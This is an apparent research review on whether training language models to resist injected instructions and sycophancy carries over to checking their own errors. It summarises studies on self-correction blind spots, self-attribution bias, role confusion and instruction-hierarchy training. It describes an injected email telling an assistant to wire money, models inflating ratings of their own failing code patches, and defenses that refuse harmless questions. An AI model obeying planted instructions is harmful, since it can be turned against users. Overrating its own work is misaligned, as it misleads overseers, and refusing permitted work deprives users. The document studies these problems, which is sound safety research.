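# Does training skepticism toward inputs generalize to skepticism toward oneself?

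## What would it mean for distrust of inputs to carry over to oneself?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Their developers train them to distrust some of what they read, such as a user's wrong answer or a command a stranger has hidden in a web page. Input skepticism is a model's readiness to check or reject content from users, tools or documents. Self-skepticism is the same readiness toward its own output. Developers put a good deal of work into input skepticism, and it would be convenient if that work also produced self-skepticism, because a model working through a long task rereads much of its own earlier output.

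A model can be skeptical of its inputs without being skeptical of itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives an example in which a chat model is asked what 1 + 1 makes and is given the line "The answer is 3." When the line comes at the end of the user's message, the model objects, answers 2 and briefly explains the arithmetic. When the experimenter inserts the same line at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue, it ends its turn without correcting the error, even though the first case shows that it can. Tsui measures this gap on a larger scale as the self-correction blind spot, the share of correction lost when an identical error appears in the model's turn instead of the user's.

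Nobody in that example had trained the model to distrust anything in particular. The further question is about transfer, which happens when training one behaviour changes another that nobody trained. If developers teach a model to reject "The answer is 3" more reliably when it comes from users, does the model also get better at rejecting it when it comes from itself? Transfer of this kind is at least possible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that it had trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas. Misconduct then fell to zero in tests where the model faced a dilemma itself while operating tools. Catching an error takes different abilities from behaving well, so the result does little more than make transfer plausible here.

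### One stream of text, divided by roles

A chat model receives a conversation as one flat sequence of tokens. The code that produces this sequence is called the chat template. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the template puts special marker tokens around each message, starts each with a role that identifies its source, and joins the messages together. The system role holds the deployer's instructions, the user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Programs in which a model acts for someone often add a tool role for material such as search results. In the notation of *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the assistant role also covers the model's reasoning and chosen actions.

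A model's own earlier words are also input. In one of Lambert's illustrations, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model answers just six, and the user asks whether it is sure. The template then formats the whole conversation again, and the model receives its own answer in the same form as the user's two questions, except for the label showing who wrote it.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user and a system message and compared the models' internal representations. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the representation of the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own when asked, and none of the other 12 could. This internal mark seems to influence whether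 a model claims a message, because the models became more inclined to claim a user's message as their own when Li and colleagues edited it to carry the mark, though the size of the effect varied widely.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that, across four model architectures, the style of a passage determined which role the model's internal states assigned to it, and the role tags gave no reliable boundary. This is probably compatible with Li and colleagues' finding. They held the wording fixed, so only the label could make a difference. A label can have an effect under those conditions and still be overridden by style when the two conflict.

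It is therefore not always clear which words count as the model's own. An experimenter can write a mistake and put it under the assistant label, as in the 1 + 1 case. This is a planted error, and the model may or may not treat it as its own. A natural error is one the model generated. A model can also receive text written by another copy of itself. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a Claude model that directs other copies of Claude should treat their reports as conversational inputs, the same category as search results and shared documents, even though the same weights produced them.

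A model's ability to tell its own turns from the user's could affect transfer in either direction. If a model barely registers whose turn it is reading, it has little basis for treating the two differently, so a habit of checking users' claims might extend to its own without further training. A model that registers the difference strongly could learn to check only text labelled as someone else's. Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise their own messages, not whether they catch errors in them, so their split of 13 models against 12 does not decide between these expectations.

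### How developers train a model to distrust

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, so afterward it only continues the text it is given. After "What is the capital of France?", it may write more questions about capitals. Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies token by token. Trainers may score every assistant turn in a conversation or only the last one, but they leave the user's text out of the scoring. The model therefore learns to imitate text under the assistant label and only to respond to text under the user label. That alone might encourage a softer standard for the assistant's words, although this is a guess from the set-up, not a measured effect.

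In preference training, people or other models compare two whole replies to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the predicted preference with a check by a program, which might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and reward a match. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, applies all three methods in turn, with about a million example replies, about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand problems with checkable answers.

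Developers use these methods against two relevant problems. The first is prompt injection, where someone tries to divert a model from its task by planting instructions in material it reads. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that tells the assistant reading it to wire money to a certain bank account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the fact that a language model only predicts the next token, whereas a database can keep data strictly apart from commands. The agency doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely, which leaves training the model's judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information about the document and to be skeptical of low-quality websites. The same passage allows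 Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, so the company is not asking it to be suspicious of every input.

The other problem is sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's view, or gives in to a user's objection, more than the evidence warrants. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with first showing the behaviour at scale, and Sharma and colleagues with tracing it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Preference training can therefore cause sycophancy that later training has to remove.

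Self-correction is a different task from either. It means finding and fixing an error in one's own output without being given the right answer. Plain training against injected instructions or misleading users never requires this, because the bad content is in someone else's turn.

### Vigilance is not distrust

Psychologists and philosophers have a more exact term, epistemic vigilance, for what good training of this kind would produce. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. They described vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compared it to walking down a crowded street, where people move among strangers without hesitation because everyone keeps some watch on where the others are heading. A person who distrusted every passer-by would stay at home,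 much as a model that rejected every input would be useless.

Vigilance in this sense applies to both the source and the content of a claim. The listener judges whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim itself is believable. A logical proof is believable and a contradiction unbelievable, whoever the speaker is. Most claims fall in between, and the listener checks them against a small set of related beliefs that come to mind while understanding the sentence. If the claim clashes with those beliefs, the listener has to lower their confidence in either the speaker or what they already believed.

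Sperber and colleagues wrote about protection from other people, so applying their distinction between suspicion of a source and checking of content to a model's own output extends their work. In their account, other people are mistaken no more often than we are, and the larger danger is that their interests differ from ours and they may deceive us. That reason for suspicion mostly disappears when the source is oneself, but the ordinary chance of a mistake remains. Learning to check who might gain from a claim does not teach a model to check its own arithmetic. Checking content applies to one's own claims as well as other people's. Working out whether 1 + 1 makes 3 gives the same result whoever made the claim, and the procedure already allows for the checker to revise a prior belief.

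### Telling discernment from stubbornness

Suppose a model answers a question, and a user then objects and proposes another answer, which may be right or wrong. The correction rate, H, is how often the model yields when the user is right, and so repairs a wrong answer. The cave rate, F, is how often it yields when the user is wrong, and so abandons a right answer. A vigilant model has a high H and a low F. A stubborn model also has a low F, so F alone can't be used to tell the two apart.

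Signal-detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, turns the two rates into two more informative numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The formulas assume that each objection produces in the language model some amount of conviction that the user is right, and that the model yields whenever this conviction passes a cutoff. Conviction varies from case to case with the same spread whether or not the user is right, but its average is higher when the user is right. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread. The threshold, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages, and is negative for a model that yields readily and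 positive for a reluctant one. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to language models under pressure from users.

An invented example shows why both numbers are needed. A model starts with H = 0.90 and F = 0.60, so it corrects nearly all its errors when a user points them out, but it also gives up most of its right answers when challenged. Two training runs each make it give up fewer right answers. The last two columns of the table show how many of 100 answers are right after the challenge, assuming the user objects to every first answer and supplies the right answer whenever the model was wrong. The model's first answer is right on 70 questions in the easy set and 30 in the hard set.

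| | H | F | d′ | c | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 55 | 75 |
| Stubborn run | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.03 | +0.26 | 73 | 65 |
| Discerning run | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 83 | 87 |

A developer who looked only at the cave rate would conclude that both runs reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount, since the rate fell from 60% to 22% in one and to 20% in the other. But the stubborn run left the model no better or worse at telling a right objection from a wrong one. The model yields less to all objections, so it now keeps 40% of its errors after a user corrects them, up from 10%. Accuracy after the challenge can also mislead, because the stubborn run raises it a lot on the easy set, where the model has many right answers to protect, but lowers it on the hard set.

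In the discerning run, the threshold c rises from −0.77 to −0.22 although the model accepts right objections as often as before. c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and that midpoint shifted as the averages moved apart. It is therefore best to read c alongside H and F, and to compare a model with an earlier version of itself on the same questions.

Both kinds of run also occur outside the example, at least for a related decision. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same two formulas to study when models judge that an action, such as calling a tool, is warranted. On one benchmark, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

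Dong and colleagues then changed the threshold by training. They shifted a model's internal activations in a direction that made it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the shifted copy. This moved the threshold in four models from three developers without significantly changing discrimination. Training on correct labels also moved the threshold, but it raised discrimination too. The altered threshold carried over to six other benchmarks. A general readiness or reluctance to act can evidently spread beyond the task on which a model acquired it, which is a reason to worry that stubbornness toward users would spread too.

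When a user objects to a model's earlier answer, the model must weigh the objection against that answer, and doubting one means favouring the other. Training a model to discount objections can therefore make it more likely to stand by its own mistakes. Transfer could then be negative, meaning that training skepticism toward inputs could make a model less skeptical of itself.

### Three things the training could teach

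If training rewards a model for rejecting wrong answers supplied by users or documents, the model could succeed by learning any of at least three lessons.

In the hopeful case, the model learns to compare any claim with what it can work out for itself, whether the claim appears in an input or in its own output. It should then catch more of its own errors, with or without a user's prompting, and d′ should rise. But the gain would be limited to errors that rechecking can expose, such as a slip in a long calculation. If the model holds a false belief, it will check its answer against that same belief and accept the error again.

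Training could also merely raise the model's threshold for changing an answer. The model would learn to hold its position because doing so is rewarded in any data set where most objections are wrong. This wouldn't help it notice errors unprompted, so it should catch as many on its own as before. It should correct fewer errors after a challenge, as in the stubborn run.

The model may instead learn to rely on a surface cue, such as position, wording or format, that accompanies bad content in training but does not make it bad. If every misleading suggestion in the data opens with "I think the answer is", the model can score perfectly by discounting that phrase. The role label can also serve as a cue. Edelman and colleagues make the general point, in their work on how models track who is speaking, that several mechanisms can fit the training data almost perfectly, and the one a model happens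 to learn may fail on unfamiliar cases. A model that relies on a cue should show no change on its own errors, where the cue is absent. Its resistance to bad inputs should also weaken when the wording changes, so researchers can detect reliance on a cue without testing self-correction.

The three lessons make overlapping predictions, and real training may well teach a mixture of them. A lower cave rate is consistent with all three. If unprompted self-correction doesn't improve, that rules out a strong checking skill but not a raised threshold or a surface cue. Testing the model with correct objections helps distinguish these two, because a raised threshold makes the model fix fewer errors after such objections and a surface cue should not. Rewording the misleading inputs also helps, because the model's resistance should weaken if it depends on a surface cue but persist if it comes from a raised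 threshold.

### What a sound test needs

To test for transfer, the training must contain errors only in the inputs, which is harder to arrange than it looks. If the example replies show the assistant revising its own reasoning, the model learns self-correction directly, and a later improvement is not evidence of transfer. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has the same problem, though it is harder to see. A model that reasons at length before rejecting a user's suggestion may make and fix its own mistakes along the way, and the reward will strengthen that habit too.

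The test then has to use the model's own errors, on questions and kinds of mistakes that the training left out. It should record what the model does both with and without a challenge. It also has to include the model's correct answers, because a model that has become suspicious of everything will flag more of those as well as more of its errors, and only the increase in flagged correct answers shows that the suspicion is indiscriminate. Extra training may change which questions the model gets wrong, so a fair comparison uses both a fixed set of errors from before the training and new errors from after it.

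A control model should receive the same amount of further training, with the same method and questions but without the misleading inputs. More practice on mathematics makes a model better at mathematics, which helps it find more of its own mistakes. Without the control, an experimenter could easily credit that gain to skepticism.

Planted and natural errors need separate scores because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Tsui prefers planted errors for measuring the blind spot because an experimenter can show the identical mistake under the user's label. If the model corrects it there but not in its own turn, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. With a natural error, the model may simply lack the knowledge to correct it, so a failure is ambiguous. But natural errors are the ones that matter in use, and the model didn't write the planted ones. If models identify the speaker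 largely by style, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* suggests, they may process a planted mistake as someone else's text despite its label. A model that improved on planted errors but not on natural ones might only have become better at detecting foreign text in its own turn, which is still skepticism toward inputs.

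## Do models judge their own words more leniently than the same words from someone else?

Models usually judge their own words more leniently than the same words from someone else, unless they were trained to revise their own work. The difference is very large for planted errors and much harder to measure for natural ones. Skepticism toward inputs would have to overcome this leniency to become skepticism toward oneself. A model that corrects errors well when they come from users but poorly when they are its own can already find them, so more practice on users' mistakes might not improve how it corrects itself.

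### Identical errors in different turns

Tsui built Self-Correction Bench from three sets of questions, each paired with a wrong answer. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, and the wrong answers are either one step off or the wrong choice between two numbers. The second has 1,313 grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 wrote a solution with one faulty step for each, and a second model checked that the faulty step led to a wrong result. The third has 448 harder math problems, with solutions containing real mistakes made by a language model other than the one being tested. As in the 1 + 1 example, Tsui put each wrong answer either in the user's turn or in the model's.

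A response counts as a correction if it reaches the right final answer. If A(user) and A(model) are the shares of such responses with the error in each place, then

blind spot = 1 − A(model) / A(user)

The result is 0 for a model that does equally well in both places and 1 for a model that never recovers from an error in its own turn. By convention, it is also 0 for a model that never corrects the user. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, reached the right answer on 65.2% of the word problems when the error was in the user's turn and on 1.9% when it was in its own. Its blind spot on these problems is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot over 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

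| Average share of right final answers | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| Grade-school word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, two Llama 4 models corrected 95% and 98% of the errors in their own turn, while Qwen3 14B corrected 0.4%. Still, the blind spot persisted when Tsui allowed longer replies or more random sampling. It averaged 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles. Two closed models from Anthropic had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

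Moving the error from the user's turn to the model's also changes its position in the conversation. When a user states a wrong answer, the model begins a new turn, and commenting on the answer is a natural way to begin. When the wrong answer is in the model's own turn, the reply is already under way, and on a trivial question it is already complete. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, and claims only an effect of role, not of authorship. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from models never starting to check, rather than checking too leniently.

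### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui tested natural errors by collecting wrong answers that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had given to mathematical and factual questions, then showing each answer to the same model as if a user had written it. The blind-spot formula is not useful here because the collections include only errors that the model left uncorrected in its own turn. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. In the larger of the two collections, excluding the two hardest sources of problems raised the share caught only to between 10% and 13%.

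These figures are far below those for planted errors. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65% of the planted errors in word problems under the user's label, but only about 10% of its own mathematical errors under the same label. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but the gap probably comes mainly from selection, since planted errors fall on questions the model can often answer, whereas natural errors occur on questions it has already gotten wrong. Tsui treats the low figures as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, because it is unclear whether the remaining failures come from missing knowledge. Some of the successes could also be lucky second attempts, because any response that reaches the right answer counts.

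This limits how much even complete transfer could help. If training made one of these small models treat its own errors exactly as it treats a user's, it would fix roughly one natural error in ten, rather than two in three. A larger gain would require the training to make it better at finding errors from any source.

Self-correction may fix an even smaller share of a stronger model's errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that stronger models' errors are "deeper" and therefore harder to correct. This result fits the selection account, but because each model was tested on its own errors, the comparison doesn't separate the model's skill from the difficulty of its errors.

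Models can also be lenient when asked outright to judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (proposed code changes) for real software issues and then rate each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own test suites showed which patches worked. The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures below are for one rating model.

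| Who wrote the patch | Where the rating model sees it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The rating model | User's turn of a new conversation | 0.99 |
| The rating model | Its own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| The rating model | The same turn as the rating | 0.89 |
| Another model | The assistant's turn | 0.99 |

The fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 means the model became worse at telling good patches from bad ones. AUROC depends only on how the ratings order the patches, so adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged. The model's ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. This loss of discrimination is worse than a shift in threshold because changing the cutoff can't repair it.

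The model rated its own patch accurately when a user presented it in a new conversation, and it rated another model's patch accurately under the assistant label. It was lenient when its own patch appeared in its own turn. Average ratings across many pairs of models follow a similar pattern, with the most inflation where a model rates its own patches. This rules out the explanation that one prompt simply produces higher scores than another.

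Fixed test examples therefore understate the bias. A developer might test how well a model reviews its own code by pasting stored patches from people or other models into the assistant's turn. The model would score 0.99 on that test, but only 0.89 in deployment, on patches it wrote itself. Ratings of how risky an action was were generally more lenient too, and letting a model reason for longer did not reliably prevent this.

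Tsui's planted errors are also fixed examples, yet they produced a large gap. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a judgement and Tsui did not. On this reading, a model with someone else's error placed in its own turn mostly fails to start checking, but judges fairly when asked. When the text is its own, its judgement is biased too. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies used different tasks and measures.

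### What the model is told about authorship

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate patches in a user's message, attributing each patch to the rating model, to another model or to nobody. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The attribution probably had little effect because nothing else changed. The patch was still something a user had brought for review, and the conversation contained no earlier action by the model for it to defend. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their self-assessment, but they leave the cause to future work.

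On a simpler task, how a model treated an answer depended on a statement about who wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked it for a final answer, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In most conditions they added advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and received no advice.

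Some of that difference is noise, because a model that can't see its first answer may drift from it at random. But Kumaran and colleagues also calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave each option. When Gemma received no advice, its average confidence in its first answer stayed the same if that answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, confidence rose by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though seeing the answer gave Gemma no new evidence.

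The effect vanished when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Perhaps telling a model that an answer came from elsewhere can remove a bias that merely telling it the answer is its own can't create. The material also differs. A choice between "a" and "b" has no style for a model to recognise, so most of the information about authorship comes from the statement about who chose it, whereas a patch contains many other clues.

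The researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers is even, a question it could always answer, and then replaced the answer in its own turn with the wrong one. Gemma corrected this planted error in 74.5% of trials, so it was not simply copying what it saw. Unlike Self-Correction Bench, the experiment gave the model a second question and explicit permission to change its answer, and some trials also included advice.

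Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Imagine an ideal observer who is 80% confident of an answer and hears that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reduced its confidence by an average of 2.6 times the ideal amount. At that rate the drop in the example would be 0.44 instead of 0.17, and the model would switch. With the first answer visible the ratio was 2.0, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it. Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the weight it deserved.

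When Gemma's input included both its own answer and contrary advice, the two biases nearly cancelled, and its confidence was only about 0.09 too high on average. Training it only to resist advice would remove the excessive deference but leave the bias toward its own answer, which is one way negative transfer could arise. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this by training the model.

### Noticing a fault only when asked

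Reasoning models revise their own work as they write, and on Self-Correction Bench they have little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on two of the three sets when the error was in its own turn than when it was in the user's. But a model can have a small blind spot and still correct errors poorly, because the blind spot is only a comparison of its performance in the two positions. The 8-billion-parameter version reached the right answer on 49.1% of the harder mathematics problems when the error was in the user's turn and 48.9% when it was in its own, so its blind spot there is close to zero even though it fails on about half the problems.

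Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models from the same family in another way. They collected passages of reasoning that were empty rambling, addressed an unrelated or slightly altered question, or contained mistakes. They first asked the models whether each passage was useful for solving the problem. Then they inserted the same passages at the start of the models' own reasoning and let the models continue from there.

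When asked, the larger models identified almost all the passages about unrelated questions. When the same passages appeared in their own reasoning, accuracy fell sharply. The largest drop for any kind of passage was 92% of the original accuracy. Size did not help against short unrelated passages, where the smallest model got 1.3 times as many answers right as the largest. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model and found that in 28 it had continued in the style of the inserted passage. In 29 of the 30, the model reconsidered at least once, but it checked only its current line of reasoning and did not detect that it was solving the wrong problem.

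The models could recognise a useless passage when asked to classify it, but they evidently did not apply this skill to their own reasoning. It is less clear that they failed because the passage appeared as their own. The classification question specified what fault to look for, while nothing in the insertion test prompted them to look. The models were also bad at classifying passages that contained mistakes, and much worse at this than at solving the same problems from scratch, so for those passages they had little skill to carry over.

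Reminding the models to check only partly restored their accuracy. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes changed average accuracy by at most 0.05 in either direction. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted passage, accuracy rose by 0.15 to 0.34 for passages with mistakes and for full-length passages about an altered question, but it still reached at most about half its normal level.

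### What narrows the gap

Tsui got a much stronger effect by adding "Wait" after a planted error in the model's turn. Without any training, this cut the average blind spot of the 14 non-reasoning models by 89.3% and raised accuracy on the word problems from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed but were not using it.

Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything could score very well. Results on it therefore don't show whether "Wait" helps models tell errors from correct text, and the same limit applies to the training result.

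Tsui got that result by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which are a reasoning model's worked solutions, including its false starts and corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it learned a fairly general habit.

| Right final answers, Llama 3.1 8B | User's turn, before | User's turn, after | Model's turn, before | Model's turn, after |
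|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| Grade-school word problems | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

The model did get better at correcting errors in its own turn, but the blind-spot figure overstates the gain. On two of the three sets, the model also got worse at correcting the user's errors, which narrowed the gap between the two. The blind spot on trivial questions fell from 83% to 9%, but it would have fallen only to 22% if performance on the user's errors had held steady. The experiment trained self-correction directly, so it doesn't test whether skepticism toward inputs transfers to the model's own words. It does give limited evidence about the reverse direction, since a large gain in self-correction brought no consistent gain in correcting others.

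An easier remedy would be to show the model its work as if it were someone else's. Khullar and colleagues obtained accurate ratings by moving a patch into a new conversation, and many users do something similar when they ask for a review in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this practice on 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were justified.

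Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6%, reliably better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7% (p = 0.004). A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, close enough to the fresh-session score that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had also reported a clear advantage for fresh-session reviews over single reviews. Song withdrew that claim after excluding one run with doubtful records and finding that the advantage came from a single run.

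Anyone who wants a second review should therefore probably start a new session, but there is no good evidence that a fresh session beats one ordinary self-review. Even the narrower result has a confound, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean. Song's main experiment may also hide a benefit of fresh sessions, because it used only planted errors. If models are most lenient toward text they have just generated, a fresh session should help most with errors the model made itself.

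### Why the gap exists

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. In five widely used collections of ordinary example replies, the median reply contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", and at least 95% of replies contained no more than one. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, although those texts are much longer. A model trained on ordinary replies therefore gets few examples of an assistant changing its mind midway. It does learn to object to other people's mistakes. The models used 179.5% more correction words when the error in a word problem was in the user's turn than when it was in their own.

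The fine-tuning experiment supports this account, and so do results from the Qwen3 models, which can run with or without long reasoning. After a planted error, the 14B version reached the right answer 84% of the time with reasoning switched on and 12% with it switched off. The weights are the same in both modes, so the model can recover from the error in either, but training seems to have taught it to do so mainly when it reasons at length.

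Whose turn an error appears in has some influence of its own. In two small models, Tsui recorded the internal activations at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between errors placed in the user's turn and in the model's own. This average gives a direction in activation space that tracks whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B along it, toward the state for a user's error, raised accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The same direction also improved Llama's accuracy on the other two question sets, so it isn't specific to one kind of problem.

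Role is only part of the explanation, however. Even a stronger shift raised Llama's correction rate only to 31.4%, about half its rate when the error really was in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, yet it led to more corrections than the shift did. A model must therefore have at least one other way to correct errors while still treating the words as its own.

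Familiarity may also make a model more lenient, because the model assigns high probability to its own phrasing and might mistake that for correctness. Familiarity alone isn't enough, since Khullar and colleagues found no such leniency when a user presented the model's own patch. It also isn't necessary for the blind spot on planted errors, which the models had not written. It may still strengthen the effect of the label, since models judge who is speaking partly by style.

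Commitment would mean that a model favours an answer because it has already given it. This explanation fits Kumaran and colleagues' results best, and people also tend to judge their own past choices favourably. Most experiments make commitment hard to distinguish from familiarity, because a model's only record of its commitments is the text itself. The single-letter answers help because they have no distinctive phrasing to be familiar with, yet Gemma still stuck to them until it was told that another model had chosen them.

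Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account of the blind spot. They track how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model writes, and argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when the spectral radius ρ, a measure of this growth, is at least 1. They also derive how strong a prompt such as "Wait" must be to trigger correction: its strength must exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). This threshold is zero or negative when ρ is at least 1, so it is uninformative for models that have a blind spot. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but their own theorem implies that there is no blind spot at that value, so the theory does not yet explain the effect.

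Of these accounts, training data is the best-supported explanation for why models don't start checking their own work, because changing the data changed the behaviour. Commitment, perhaps along with familiarity, better explains why models that do check their work rate it too highly. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that training against bad inputs will, by itself, make models more skeptical of their own work. If the example replies only criticise what users and documents say, they add correction words only where models already use them. They also give the model no practice in retracting its own answers.

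## What does a model learn when it is trained to resist injected instructions?

When developers train a model to resist injected instructions, they teach it which messages to obey. If the examples are narrow, the model also learns surface cues and starts to reject harmless text that resembles an attack. Varied examples reduce that problem, and the resulting resistance holds up against attacks that were not in the training data. The main studies of this training did not measure whether the model also becomes more careful about its own answers, so that remains unknown.

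### How the training works

Developers start by ranking the roles that instructions can come from. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced such a ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. They trained models to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranked ones. Willison (2024) noted that the OpenAI team did not want models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, since some are harmless.

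OpenAI's current ranking puts system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. In this scheme the system message comes from OpenAI, and the developer message from whoever builds an application on the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Let C₁ be the set of responses that the top role's instructions allow, C₂ the set that the next role's instructions allow, and so on. The model begins with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranking:

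Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A lower role's instructions can therefore narrow the model's choice of response only when the model can follow them without breaking a higher role's instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a developer who tells the model to act as a math tutor and never give away answers. A user then asks for only the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. No response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's demand and offer a hint, such as the factored equation.

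A training step pairs a trusted instruction, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", with a lower-ranked message designed to make the model break it. The model writes several replies, a program checks whether each one follows the trusted instruction, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed more likely.

The ranking does not include the assistant role, and the reward does not depend on whether the model's earlier statements were true. GPT-5-Mini, the model Guo and colleagues trained, reasons before it answers, so the training might still incidentally give it a little practice at correcting itself.

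### Cues that stand in for an attack

Two widely studied defenses use simpler training. StruQ puts trusted instructions and outside data in separate fields and fine-tunes the model to obey only the instruction field. SecAlign adds preference training on pairs of good and bad replies. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both defenses on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with harmless prompts only, so every refusal was a mistake.

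They first tested the effect of position by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. They counted a question as refused if the reply contained no usable answer to it. The table shows refusals on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model and defense | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defense | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
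| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defense | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

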